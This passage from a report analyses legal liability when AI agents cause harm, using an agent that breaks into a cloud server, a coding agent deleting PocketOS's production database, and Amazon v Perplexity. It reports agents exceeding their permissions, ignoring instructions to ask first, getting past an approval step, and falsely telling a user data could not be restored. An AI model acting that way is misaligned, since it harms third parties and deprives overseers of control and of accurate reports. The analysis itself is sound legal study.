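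Some experts don't think the absence of intent should end the matter. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company" over the Medicare portal, because its security was woeful and it could easily have prevented the intrusion. Dana McKay of RMIT University found it "a bit disingenuous" to call the models misaligned when their makers program them to overcome obstacles. Both complaints are about carelessness, which section 478.1 does not punish, so they do not answer Hattie's point about proof. They support changing the law better than they support a charge under this offence. They also apply more strongly to a company that trains and runs its own agents than to a man trying to get into a gym class.

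### Harm that somebody should have expected

Civil liability does not always require intent. Jeannie Paterson, a law professor, argued after the gym case that whoever deploys an agent can be responsible for the foreseeable harm it does, according to a summary in AInauten's *AI agents aren’t legally responsible for any harm that they cause*. Developers could also be liable, depending on the circumstances. Australian law firms give their business clients similar advice. Mallesons expects organisations to be liable in many cases for what their agents do or fail to do, and Thomson Geer lists negligence among the risks where better design, testing or supervision could have reduced the harm.

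Monash Lens' *The rise of the ‘machine defendant’* was more doubtful in 2024. It pointed out that a negligence claim requires reasonably foreseeable harm, but AI systems often behave in ways their creators cannot predict. If nobody could have predicted the act, the claim may fail for much the same reason as the prosecution.

The strength of this objection depends on how narrowly one describes the harm. Few people would have predicted that a booking assistant would cancel the reservation of whoever was first in the queue, but many had predicted that OpenClaw might do something damaging without asking if it had access to an account. The test is about the type of harm, so the broader description is closer to the right one, and under it Paterson's argument is stronger. If Bird knew about the early bookings, he had a more specific warning than any article could have given him. Now that Aikido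 has published its results, the next user of a similar setup has even less excuse.

### The Australian government's response

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published a notice the day after ABC's report. ASD (2026) described the removal as an action that the user had not explicitly approved and the agent could not reverse. It classed the behaviour as specification gaming, in which a system finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user meant. It also said that ambiguous instructions, poorly enforced boundaries and software vulnerabilities make unsafe actions more likely; all three seem to have been present in Melbourne.

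The notice advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and not to give them broad access. That advice might not have stopped Bird, since booking a gym class sounds low-risk. The danger came from the shared system in which the agent carried out the task. ASD also recommends that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly where it may deal with outside services or other users, which fits this case better. The notice advises organisations that build websites and online services to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly. It has no separate advice for the companies that train the models or the projects that turn them into agents.

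Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a firmer response to the Medicare incident, including a taskforce to consider law enforcement and new legislation. Information Age reports that the national AI standards expected in 2027 may require AI firms to report when they mistakenly hack other companies. Such a requirement would not obviously apply to a private user like Bird, whose agent took a place from another member of his gym.

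## How negligence and strict liability would apply: a Singapore working group's test case

No court seems to have decided how negligence law applies when an agent harms a stranger in a way its user never asked for. Solicitors Journal surveyed the common law in August 2026 and found no case directly on point. But in May, three months before the Melbourne gym booking made the news, IMDA's working group published a similar hypothetical case and discussed the law in some detail.

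### Alice's midnight class

Alice, the end user, has an AI personal assistant from Company Y, the system provider. It operates a web browser by clicking and typing. Y's terms of use allow everyday jobs such as restaurant bookings and forbid illegal activities. They also warn that the agent may sometimes do unexpected things and make the user responsible for whatever it does. Alice has given the agent a link to a document, stored on the servers of a cloud provider, Z, that contains her name, phone number and card details. With each new task, she tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact, such as making a purchase.

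One day Alice asks the agent to sign up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance at that time, so the agent cannot open the document. It breaks into Z's servers to get it, although Z has industry-standard security. The break-in causes further downtime, which costs Z money. It also makes other customers' documents public, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. In its reasoning before the break-in, the agent had written that the step was high-impact and should be raised with Alice, but that she was asleep and the class might soon fill up.

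The group chose a consumer product and injured outsiders because contract law helps least there. Ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it, and neither Z nor its other customers had one with Y. (Z presumably had one with Alice, whose document it stored, but the group treated Z as a third party.)

### Did anyone owe Z a duty?

To win in negligence, Z must show that a defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss that was not too remote. Singapore courts decide whether a duty exists by considering whether harm was reasonably foreseeable, how close and direct the relationship between the two sides was (proximity), and policy.

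The group agreed that carelessness by any of the parties could foreseeably damage Z. Proximity was harder to establish, because Y had no dealings with Z. If Y owes Z a duty merely because its agent might end up on Z's servers, Y owes one to everyone with a server, and courts are reluctant to recognise a duty to the whole world.

One possible reply is that companies intend these products to be used widely, and people already expect companies to fix security flaws after release. Some members also argued that whoever controls how an agent works and where it can go should have its possible victims in mind. This argument seems stronger here, since Y's agent could harm so many strangers only because it had a browser that reaches nearly any website. But the same is true of every general-purpose agent, and a duty that broad would need limits, which the group did not try to set.

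### What each party could have done

On breach, the group started from what each party controlled and worked out what it could reasonably have done.

| Party | Reasonable measures in this case | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to follow instructions, build in safeguards against illegal or harmful acts, disclose where they fail | It cannot foresee every use of the model |
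| Tool provider | Perhaps block websites known to be harmful | The browser tool worked correctly and clicked where the model's output told it to |
| Company Y | Test whether the agent disobeys or breaks the law, add safeguards if it does, offer approval features, disclose remaining risks | It did warn Alice, though only in general terms |
| Alice | Tell the agent to ask first, watch what it does | She did tell it, and watching would have meant staying up |
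| Z | Maintain standard security, perhaps use tests that keep automated visitors out | It may not have known that agents used its service |

The group suggested judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user", because Y sold the agent to the general public. It doubted that such a user must monitor an agent constantly, which would defeat much of the purpose of having one.

Members found it hard to decide how many safeguards are enough for the companies. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) refers to an American rule of thumb, the Learned Hand test, under which a defendant is negligent only if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose that one booking in 100,000 leads to a break-in that does $500,000 of damage. The expected harm is then $5 per booking. If confining the agent to approved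 websites would have prevented that harm at a cost of $1 per booking in extra work and lost convenience, Y was careless not to do so. But the probability of a break-in is hard to estimate. Y might test class bookings, but it sells an agent for almost any task and cannot test every task in every circumstance.

Alice's instruction to ask first was also a weak safeguard, because it was only a sentence in a prompt and relied on the model to apply it. A block in ordinary software would have been harder to get round, though not impossible. The group discussed a real agent that had fixed a bug in a company's code and needed the head of engineering's approval to release the fix. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way past the approval step.

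Everybody in Alice's case may therefore have taken reasonable care without preventing the break-in. If so, nobody was negligent, and Z and its customers must bear their own losses.

### Proving the cause

Suppose Y was careless because it never tested whether its agent obeyed instructions to ask first. Z must still show that the carelessness made a difference. The agent's behaviour came from the model's training, Y's design and Alice's prompt together, and the companies hold nearly all the evidence about the first two.

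Members disagreed about how serious this is. Some replied that courts have long divided blame among several careless parties and can learn to do so here. Others thought AI was different from anything courts had handled before. An expert can read ordinary code and look for the error, but no set number of training examples makes a model properly trained, and it is hard to check whether all the examples were correctly labelled or represented real conditions.

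The agent's written reasoning would help Alice because it suggests that the agent registered her instruction and set it aside, so better wording would have changed nothing. But such reasoning is generated text and may leave out steps that led to the action. IMDA cites research arguing that it is not an explanation, and research finding it highly informative nonetheless. A court could reasonably treat it as a lead to check against other evidence. Records of tool calls, which ordinary software keeps, can show that the agent never sent Alice a message, but not whether it would have asked her if she had been awake.

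Z's experts might be able to show that by experimenting on an imitation of Z, as Aikido did with the gym. Herbosch proposes a rule that would allow some compensation even if the answer were inconclusive. When a doctor carelessly fails to give a treatment that works only sometimes, American courts may treat the patient as having lost a chance of recovery and award damages equal to the total harm multiplied by the probability that the carelessness caused it.

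Suppose trials of Y's agent end in a break-in 20 times in 1,000, and this falls to 12 in 1,000 once Y adds the safeguard it had carelessly left out. If the safeguard never causes a break-in itself, it prevents 8 out of every 20, so there is a 40% chance it would have prevented this one. Normally a claimant must show that the carelessness more likely than not caused the harm, so Z would recover nothing. Under the lost-chance rule, Z would recover $80,000 of a $200,000 loss. But such trials need the version of the model involved in the break-in, which the developer may have withdrawn by the time the case comes to court.

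### What somebody must foresee

A careless defendant who caused a loss can still escape liability if the loss was too remote, which in negligence means that its type was not reasonably foreseeable. Whether an agent's unpredictability excuses anyone depends on what had to be foreseeable, and the group distinguished three possibilities.

- The risk of harm is the possibility that the agent would injure somebody in some way. Its foreseeability matters for whether a duty exists.
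- The type of harm is a category such as financial loss or physical injury. Its foreseeability limits the damages a claimant can recover.
- The manner of harm is the particular course of events. In general nobody needs to have foreseen it.

Suppose a company uses an agent to trade, and the agent steals from other users' accounts. The company may never have imagined theft, but it should have expected that a trading agent could lose people money, if only through bad trades. The theft is therefore an unexpected way of causing a foreseeable type of harm. One view in the group was that most surprises from agents are of this kind and do not remove liability.

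As in the gym case, however, the answer depends on how broadly one describes the harm. In Alice's case, "financial loss" is foreseeable from any agent that holds card details. The group also considered the opposite view, that breaking into a cloud provider was an abnormal and disproportionate escalation for an assistant that books restaurants. "Financial loss" seems too broad, since it covers nearly every commercial injury and the requirement would then exclude almost no claims. Something like "damage from an agent entering systems without permission" is a fairer description. Under that description, Y could have argued in May 2026 that the harm was hard to foresee, but the Melbourne case and others like it have since made that argument much weaker.

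Some members went further and suggested that, because everyone in the industry knows agents do unexpected things, companies and users may have foreseen the unpredictability itself and accepted the risk, especially when they chose to give an agent more autonomy. This argument has some moral force against a company that advertises an agent's independence. As a legal rule, however, it would make every harm foreseeable, when the purpose of the foreseeability requirement is to exclude some harms. The group noted that foreseeability would remain a problem without a defined type of harm.

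Herbosch's longer *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar but more modest argument that the type of output from existing systems is generally foreseeable, even when the particular output is not. It adds that legal scholars who deny this tend to credit current AI with the traits of a general intelligence. The claim about foreseeability is easier to accept for a diagnostic tool, whose errors are wrong diagnoses, than for an agent with a browser.

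English lawyers have taken a firmer position. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding legal statement, for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts under a senior judge. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the final version, which appeared in July, says it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI does autonomously, unless "acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". This exception refers to kinds of act, whereas the Singapore group concentrated on types of harm. Y might prefer the English wording, because it is easier to argue that a break-in by a booking assistant was an unforeseeable kind of act than that the resulting loss was an unforeseeable kind of harm.

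### Whose knowledge counts: *Quoine v. B2C2*

Some civil claims also depend on what a person knew or intended. When an agent does as its user instructed, a court can attribute the user's intention to the act. When the agent departs from its instructions, the court faces the same difficulty as a prosecutor in the gym case. The closest precedent in Singapore is *Quoine v. B2C2*, a dispute over trading software. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) decided it before anyone was using agents of this kind.

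B2C2 traded cryptocurrency on an exchange that Quoine ran. Its director, Maxime Boonen, wrote its trading program, which was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. If the program could not get market data from the exchange, it offered to sell ether at a fail-safe price of 10 bitcoin per ether. One night in April 2017, an oversight at Quoine cut off the usual orders, and the fail-safe price took effect. Quoine's system was automatically buying ether for two other traders. The programs made 13 trades at about 250 times the going rate of 0.04 bitcoin.

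Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were not binding because of a mistake. That defence can succeed if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it, or in some circumstances should have known. But no human at B2C2 knew the trades were taking place.

Four of the five judges therefore examined what Boonen knew. They asked whether he had written the program knowing, actually or constructively, that only somebody who was making a mistake would ever accept such a price, and whether he meant to take advantage. He had chosen the price to cover very unusual market conditions, so the defence failed. (The majority also held that the buyers' mistake was about how the exchange would work and not about a term of the contracts.)

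WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* points out that the court considered the programmer's knowledge up to the moment of the contract. Summaries of the case often mention only what the programmer knew when writing the program. Under that narrower test, someone who discovered the problem later could keep the program running to profit from it. The same reasoning would apply to a user who learns that an agent gets past other people's limits and leaves it running.

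Lord Mance dissented. He would have decided the case by what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought, which was that something had broken. Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not agree to be bound by an obvious malfunction.

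Neither approach transfers easily to an agent built on a language model. The majority could infer the author's purposes from the program's output because the program did only what Boonen had written. An agent may take a step that nobody considered, and it has no single author. Examining the state of mind of everyone who shaped it may reveal nothing, and the parties in control could then escape liability by pointing out that they had not expected what the agent did.

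Mance's approach handles surprises better but makes commercial deals less certain, since their validity would depend on what a court later considers reasonable. It also works best when there is an obvious standard of comparison, as there was with ether. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay it, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. People who sell sponsorships at Davos would have had little reason to think this offer was a mistake.

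### Disclaimers and bargaining power

*Quoine* does not help Z, which never agreed to a contract it might want to undo. It matters more to people like Alice, whose agents make contracts for them. These people must also deal with their own contract with the agent's supplier.

A contract is a good way for parties with similar bargaining power to allocate these risks in advance. IMDA gives the example of a company whose agents buy goods and whose staff review the purchases weekly. The company can negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week. But Alice cannot negotiate with Y, so if the model developer disclaims responsibility to Y, and Y disclaims it to Alice, she bears the risk despite knowing the least about it.

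The group wondered whether disclaimers should have limits beyond those that Singapore's Unfair Contract Terms Act already sets. It also considered how disclosure can count towards reasonable care. If Y had told Alice that its agent sometimes ignores an instruction to ask first, she could have kept the agent away from her card details or booked the class herself. A warning that "the agent may take unexpected actions" would have given her nothing to act on. The group wanted warnings in language that users understand, and did not want developers to overstate an agent's reliability and then rely on a sweeping disclaimer. It admitted that specific warnings are hard to write for an agent that can do almost anything.

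Y's terms do not bind Z, though a court might consider them when deciding whether Y owed Z a duty. For both consumers and outsiders, the group suggested studying faster and simpler ways to resolve disputes, rules for particular sectors, and record-keeping duties or legal presumptions that would make proof easier.

### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, Z would not have to prove that Y was careless, but would still have to show that the agent, or a defect in it, caused the damage. Singapore's existing strict product liability rules are narrow and don't cover losses from AI, so the working group was considering a new regime.

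In the version it discussed, the model developer, the system provider and the deployer would share liability, and a claimant could sue any of them. Z might claim its whole $200,000 from Y. Y could then bring contribution proceedings, in which a court would divide the loss among the companies, partly according to how much control each had. These proceedings would involve the same technical evidence as a negligence case and could take as long. The law could therefore name one party to pay the victim first, chosen for its financial strength or its closeness to the event, and leave the companies to dispute their shares afterwards. It would be complicated to decide which party should pay first and which others should share liability.

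Courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for dangerous activities and defective products. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), water from a landowner's reservoir burst into a neighbour's mine, and the landowner had to pay without proof of negligence. Some working group members saw a useful analogy with an agent that goes beyond its expected bounds, while others hesitated to call agents dangerous things. Solicitors Journal describes another analogy, with animals. The keeper of a wild animal may be strictly liable, while the keeper of a domesticated one is usually liable only if they were at fault or knew it was dangerous. The rule for domesticated animals suits a booking assistant fairly well, because it would make users liable once they had seen their own agent misbehave.

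Several members objected that strict liability would be open-ended. Unlike a defective kettle, which can injure only so many people, an agent can make a mistake that spreads across systems its maker has never heard of, so some firms would stay out of the market. Users who never have to pay might also become careless, and a company that had invested in testing would be treated no better than one that hadn't.

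The reply to this last objection was that even a careful company released an agent knowing that agents were unpredictable. Also, if testing works, the careful company has fewer accidents to pay for, and it may get a smaller share of the damages in contribution proceedings. The objection about careless users is weaker in this case because Alice had been careful and it made no difference. The worry about open-ended liability is harder to dismiss.

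The compromises that the group listed are mostly attempts to deal with that worry, and they would affect Alice's case in very different ways:

- Strict liability only for high-risk uses would leave Z with nothing, because hardly anyone would put a class booking in that category.
- A cap on damages would pay Z and the customers up to a fixed sum.
- A limit based on distance from the agent, which the group called "one-hop" or "two-hop", might compensate Z, whose servers the agent attacked, but not the customers, whose losses came through Z and then through thieves. The customers are probably less able to bear a loss than Z is.
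- Strict liability only for products sold to consumers would cover everyone here, but would do nothing for the victims of an agent that a business uses.

The group also discussed keeping negligence but shifting the burden of proof to Y. Y would then have to show that it had been careful, which makes sense because Y has the records.

### Can existing law cope?

A majority of the group thought that the common law could deal with many cases, as it had with trading algorithms in *Quoine*, and would adapt one case at a time. The majority expected the cost and complexity of proof to be the main obstacle. The UK statement takes a similar view. David McIlwaine of Pinsent Masons says its core theme is that AI has not created a legal vacuum.

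Herbosch argues for keeping existing law on economic grounds. Liability should fall on the party that can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. For AI agents this is usually the developer, who chooses the training data and safeguards and can spread their cost through the price. The same reasoning makes manufacturers liable for their products. But a doctor who knows a tool's error rate and relies on it blindly should be responsible for the result, because otherwise developers would hold back imperfect but useful tools. A user's responsibility should increase with the user's ability to make an informed decision. Alice knew only that her agent might act unexpectedly, so she would bear little responsibility.

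Herbosch does want one substantial change, which is to treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. American law makes manufacturers strictly liable for manufacturing defects, such as a faulty component, but treats poor training as a design defect, for which the claimant generally has to show that the product could reasonably have been made safer. The change would help where the data are plainly bad, but less with an agent like Alice's, which may have broken in because its training made it persistent, a trait developers want. Herbosch also accepts that more fundamental reform may become necessary if AI keeps advancing rapidly, as it has since.

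### Dividing responsibility by what the log shows

Yao also relies on existing doctrines and offers a method for choosing among them. A court would classify the harmful step instead of the whole incident. If the person controlled every step, the AI was a tool and ordinary product law applies. The person and the AI were collaborating if the person set the goal and the agent chose the means, or if the AI gave advice and the person acted on it, as when the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. If the agent replaced the person's goal with another, it had drifted.

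A court would sort a step into one of these categories by using the agent's log to answer four questions. The answers are fairly clear in Alice's case.

1. Did a human set an overall goal? Yes, Alice wanted a place in the class.
2. Does a chain of stated sub-goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step? Yes, the agent needed her details for the booking, and they were on Z's servers.
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions? No, Alice had shared one document and had not authorised a break-in.
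4. Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by affecting third parties? Yes.

The break-in was therefore an unauthorised means to an authorised goal. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor. Someone who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods, so Alice would not automatically be liable for the break-in. Liability would instead shift to the companies that let the agent act without constraints. If Alice had knowingly let the agent use any method, she might share the liability.

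For drift, Yao uses the rule that an employer stops being liable when an employee abandons the job for their own purposes. The user would also not be liable here, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

Both comparisons do more to explain why the user should not be liable than why the developer should be. A human contractor or employee who breaks into a building is liable for it. An agent can't be, and Yao holds the companies liable in its place, but the law of contractors and employees gives no reason to do so. Herbosch's argument about the cheapest way to avoid harm could provide one. Oddly, developers also appear to face stricter liability under these categories when an agent strays from its task than when it commits a burglary to finish it, although Z's injury might be the same.

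Yao's proposed "Reasonable Agent" standard would require a developer to make the agent get confirmation before high-risk acts, show how uncertain its advice is, check periodically that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can alter unnoticed. A judge could verify most of this without understanding how the model works, which is an advantage over arguing about training data. But this approach depends heavily on the log, and the sub-goals stated in it are generated text, so they have the same weakness as the agent's remark about Alice being asleep.

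The log would also belong to a likely defendant. Yao would let courts hold missing or selective records against whoever controlled them, and accepts that strict liability serves victims better when the evidence is genuinely unavailable. Z might well be such a victim, because its own server records could show a midnight break-in without showing that an agent did it or that the agent was trying to book a class.

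## A coding agent that deleted a company's database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted a database at PocketOS, the firm that was running it, although nobody there had asked it to delete anything. The database was behind the software PocketOS makes for car rental companies, which use it for reservations, payments and customer records. Alice's assistant, by contrast, harmed a company that had no dealings with the assistant's maker.

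It was clear whose agent had deleted the database. The AI Incident Database lists PocketOS and its founder, Jer Crane, as deployers. The causes were harder to establish, because three other companies were involved. Anthropic supplied the model, Claude Opus 4.6, which was also used in the gym case. Anysphere supplied the coding tool, Cursor, and Railway hosted the database. Leib (2026) mistakenly described Cursor as Railway's product in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, a report for the American network ABC.

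### Nine seconds

Most of what is known about the deletion comes from Crane's post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate version of the software where developers test changes before customers use them. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a storage disk on Railway's servers.

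To do that, it needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give Railway instructions, and the API deleted the volume without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers depended on.

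The backups also seemed to be gone, because Railway kept them in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from companies that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping those companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. In Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups off-site, and that the deletion had only made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. If so, most of the disruption came from the time it took to learn that recovery was possible.

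### The rules the agent disregarded

The agent's written instructions came from Cursor's general prompt and PocketOS's rules for the project. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it quoted two of these instructions. One was "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!" The other prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them.

Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. In its reply, the agent treated the rule as covering the deletion anyway, because deleting a database is far worse than anything the rule mentions. A sensible employee would have drawn the same conclusion before deleting anything. Still, whoever wrote the rule left a gap, because the deletion violated the rule's purpose but not its wording.

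Crane concluded that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing", and that the real barriers belong in the token system and the API. Alice's instruction to ask first was also only advisory.

### Six conditions

The outage required all six conditions below. If any one had been absent, PocketOS would probably have lost a few hours at most.

| Condition | Who controlled it |
|---|---|
| The model's answer to a credential problem was to delete storage | Anthropic, through training; Cursor and PocketOS, through their written rules |
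| Cursor carried out the command and nobody stopped it | Cursor, through its safeguards; PocketOS, through its approval settings |
| The agent could read a file containing the token | PocketOS |
| The token could delete production storage | Railway, which designed the tokens; PocketOS, which created this one |
| The API deleted the volume immediately | Railway |
| No recent backup appeared to exist | Railway, whose system hid the backups; PocketOS, which kept no recent copy elsewhere |

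Two entries are uncertain. PocketOS has not made public whether it let Cursor run commands without approval. The companies also disagree about whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that they could not, whereas Abdelwahab lists several kinds, the narrowest of which works only in a single environment of one project. But Abdelwahab admits that Railway didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the job required. On either account, Railway is partly responsible for how much the token could do.

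Everyone involved could truthfully point to something someone else had failed to do. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had been granted a token with full permissions. Information Age reports that when critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it". Both descriptions are fair. PocketOS had created a powerful token and left it where the agent could read it, but had not given it to the agent for this task.

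Outsiders also disagreed about who was to blame. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that online opinion held Crane responsible. The Daily WTF, a site about bad software, criticised Railway for issuing tokens with unrestricted permissions and PocketOS for storing one. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Their likely defences are that Cursor had no way of knowing what a stray token gave access to, and that Anthropic controlled neither the token nor the API.

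Formal methods exist for dividing a harm among several causes, but it is simpler to start with how much effort each precaution would have taken. Railway could have taken one with very little effort. Customers who deleted a volume through its website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but Railway had not extended this to the API. It did so within days of the incident, as Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced.

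Crane had asked for a stricter safeguard, a confirmation by text message or email that no agent could complete. That would interrupt the many automated scripts that rely on the API. Delaying permanent deletion avoids this problem and protects customers from faulty scripts and tired employees as well as agents.

American courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence, because accepting it would discourage companies from making repairs. However, Railway's website already had the delay before the deletion, so PocketOS could use it to argue that Railway knew about the danger and how to deal with it. PocketOS could also have taken simple precautions, such as deleting the token after use or keeping a recent backup with another company.

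### When the victim ran the agent

A deployer's carelessness gives a stranger harmed by its agent a reason to sue, but it weakens the deployer's own claim when the deployer is the victim. PocketOS bore the loss from the start and could recover money only by showing that a supplier should pay. Its contracts with its suppliers would probably matter more than the general law of negligence.

Cursor has a feature that runs code without anyone reviewing it. Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, customers who enable it are "assuming all risks associated with the execution of automatically generated code", including data loss. The current terms postdate the incident, but ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks such documents, captured the version in force from January, and it already put this risk on the user. The broader rule that users bear all risks of relying on Cursor's suggestions dates from June 2025,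 according to *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025).

If PocketOS had left the feature off and Cursor ran the command anyway, the clause about automatic execution would not apply. But the current terms also limit Cursor's total liability to whatever the customer paid in the previous six months, or $100 if that is more. A firm paying $200 a month could recover at most $1,200, however large its loss. (A company that has negotiated its own agreement with Cursor is subject to that instead.)

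PocketOS might argue, as Moffatt did, that it relied on misleading statements. Cursor's documentation, as Crane quotes it, describes guardrails that "can stop" actions capable of destroying production environments. But "can stop" is a weaker promise than "will stop", and Cursor's cap is meant to cover every kind of claim, as far as the law allows.

Railway's terms are slightly more generous. Its *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) caps damages at twelve months' fees, but excludes liability for the "loss, interruption, delay or recovery of any data". It also makes customers responsible for backups and warns that Railway should not be "the sole repository" of their material. PocketOS may have been on a different plan, but Railway's *Terms of Service*, which apply more widely, also cap damages and cover customers' responsibility for their credentials.

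The enterprise agreement lifts these limits for gross negligence. Under California law, which governs the agreement, that means roughly an extreme departure from ordinary care. PocketOS could point to the missing delay and to Railway's encouragement of customers to connect AI agents to its platform, although the agent in this case did not use the connection Railway was promoting. The argument would be hard to win because Railway had off-site backups and restored the data.

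Once the data was recovered, the losses left to claim for were mostly staff time, lost business and annoyed customers, which are the kinds of loss that both suppliers try hardest to exclude in their terms. The rental companies had contracts with PocketOS, so they would naturally complain to it first. A small firm in this position can owe its customers more than it can claim back from its suppliers. It may also get less help than Alice would from laws against unfair terms, since many of those laws protect only consumers.

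Anthropic's position is less clear because PocketOS used Anthropic's model through another company's product. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in September that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question.

### Replit, where one company supplied both

There were fewer companies to blame when an agent made by Replit deleted a live database in July 2025. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur who was testing the agent. Fortune (2025) reported that it held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. Replit supplied both the agent and the environment in which the database ran, so it could not blame a separate host for allowing the deletion or a separate toolmaker for ordering it. It could also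 fix both the agent and the environment, and it changed its product afterwards. Having a single supplier makes the responsible company easier to identify but does not necessarily make the product safer. For example, Railway customer johanstivenrengifo reported in *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* that Railway's own built-in agent had deleted a disk of database backups after a request to analyse a connection error.

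### What an agent's confession is worth

Crane's post became famous largely because of the agent's reply, which included "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this as the agent admitting its fault on the record. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* was more cautious, noting that agents can be sycophantic. When the agent wrote its confession, an upset user wanted to know why it had destroyed the database.

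Courts take a person's confession seriously partly because people seldom make false admissions that will lose them money or freedom. This reason doesn't apply to an agent, which has neither. Agents also commonly apologise. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and then wrote that it was to blame. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes another agent that apologised after deleting 48,000 files in under two minutes.

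An apology is useful evidence of fault only if agents apologise more often when they are at fault than when they aren't. Suppose that, after a user complains, agents apologise 95% of the time when they caused the problem and 90% of the time when they didn't. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the agent was at fault should raise that only to about 51% after reading the apology, since 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51. The real rates are unknown, but a system trained to be agreeable could easily have rates this close together.

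Parts of the PocketOS confession can be checked against better evidence. The conversation would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion, and Railway's records show the request it received. The agent's explanation that it guessed the deletion would affect only staging is plausible, but no log can confirm it. The confession also doesn't mention the token, the lack of a delay in the API or PocketOS's missing backup, so anyone who relied on it alone would blame the agent for a loss that also depended on three companies' choices.

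An agent can also be wrong about facts that are easy to check. Replit's agent told Lemkin that the database could not be restored. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data, which he would have lost permanently if he had believed the agent.

A re-creation like Aikido's would provide better evidence of why the PocketOS agent acted as it did. Investigators could run the same task many times with a harmless token and an imitation database, then change "git commands" to "commands" in the rule, repeat the runs, and count how often the agent still deleted the database.

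## Amazon v. Perplexity: whether an agent's act is its user's act

Unlike the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, which used a token nobody had given it for the job, the agent in *Amazon v. Perplexity* had customers' deliberate permission to enter their Amazon accounts. The dispute is about whether that permission was enough. Amazon sued Perplexity, the agent's supplier, in November 2025. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, decided that the customers, not Perplexity, were probably the ones using Amazon's computers.

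### The dispute over Comet

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose built-in agent, the Assistant, can find and buy products on Amazon. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer to Perplexity's chief executive, gives Amazon's version of events. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few of its own Amazon accounts, and agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's agent operating in customers' accounts. It asked Perplexity to make the agent identifiable, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that bypassed the block.

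A browser normally sends each website a short text called the user-agent string, which names the software in use. According to Kaba, Comet presented itself as Google Chrome. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) explains that Perplexity had declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it. The letter gave Perplexity until 3 November 2025 to comply, and Amazon sued within two days of the deadline.

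### The customer's permission and Amazon's

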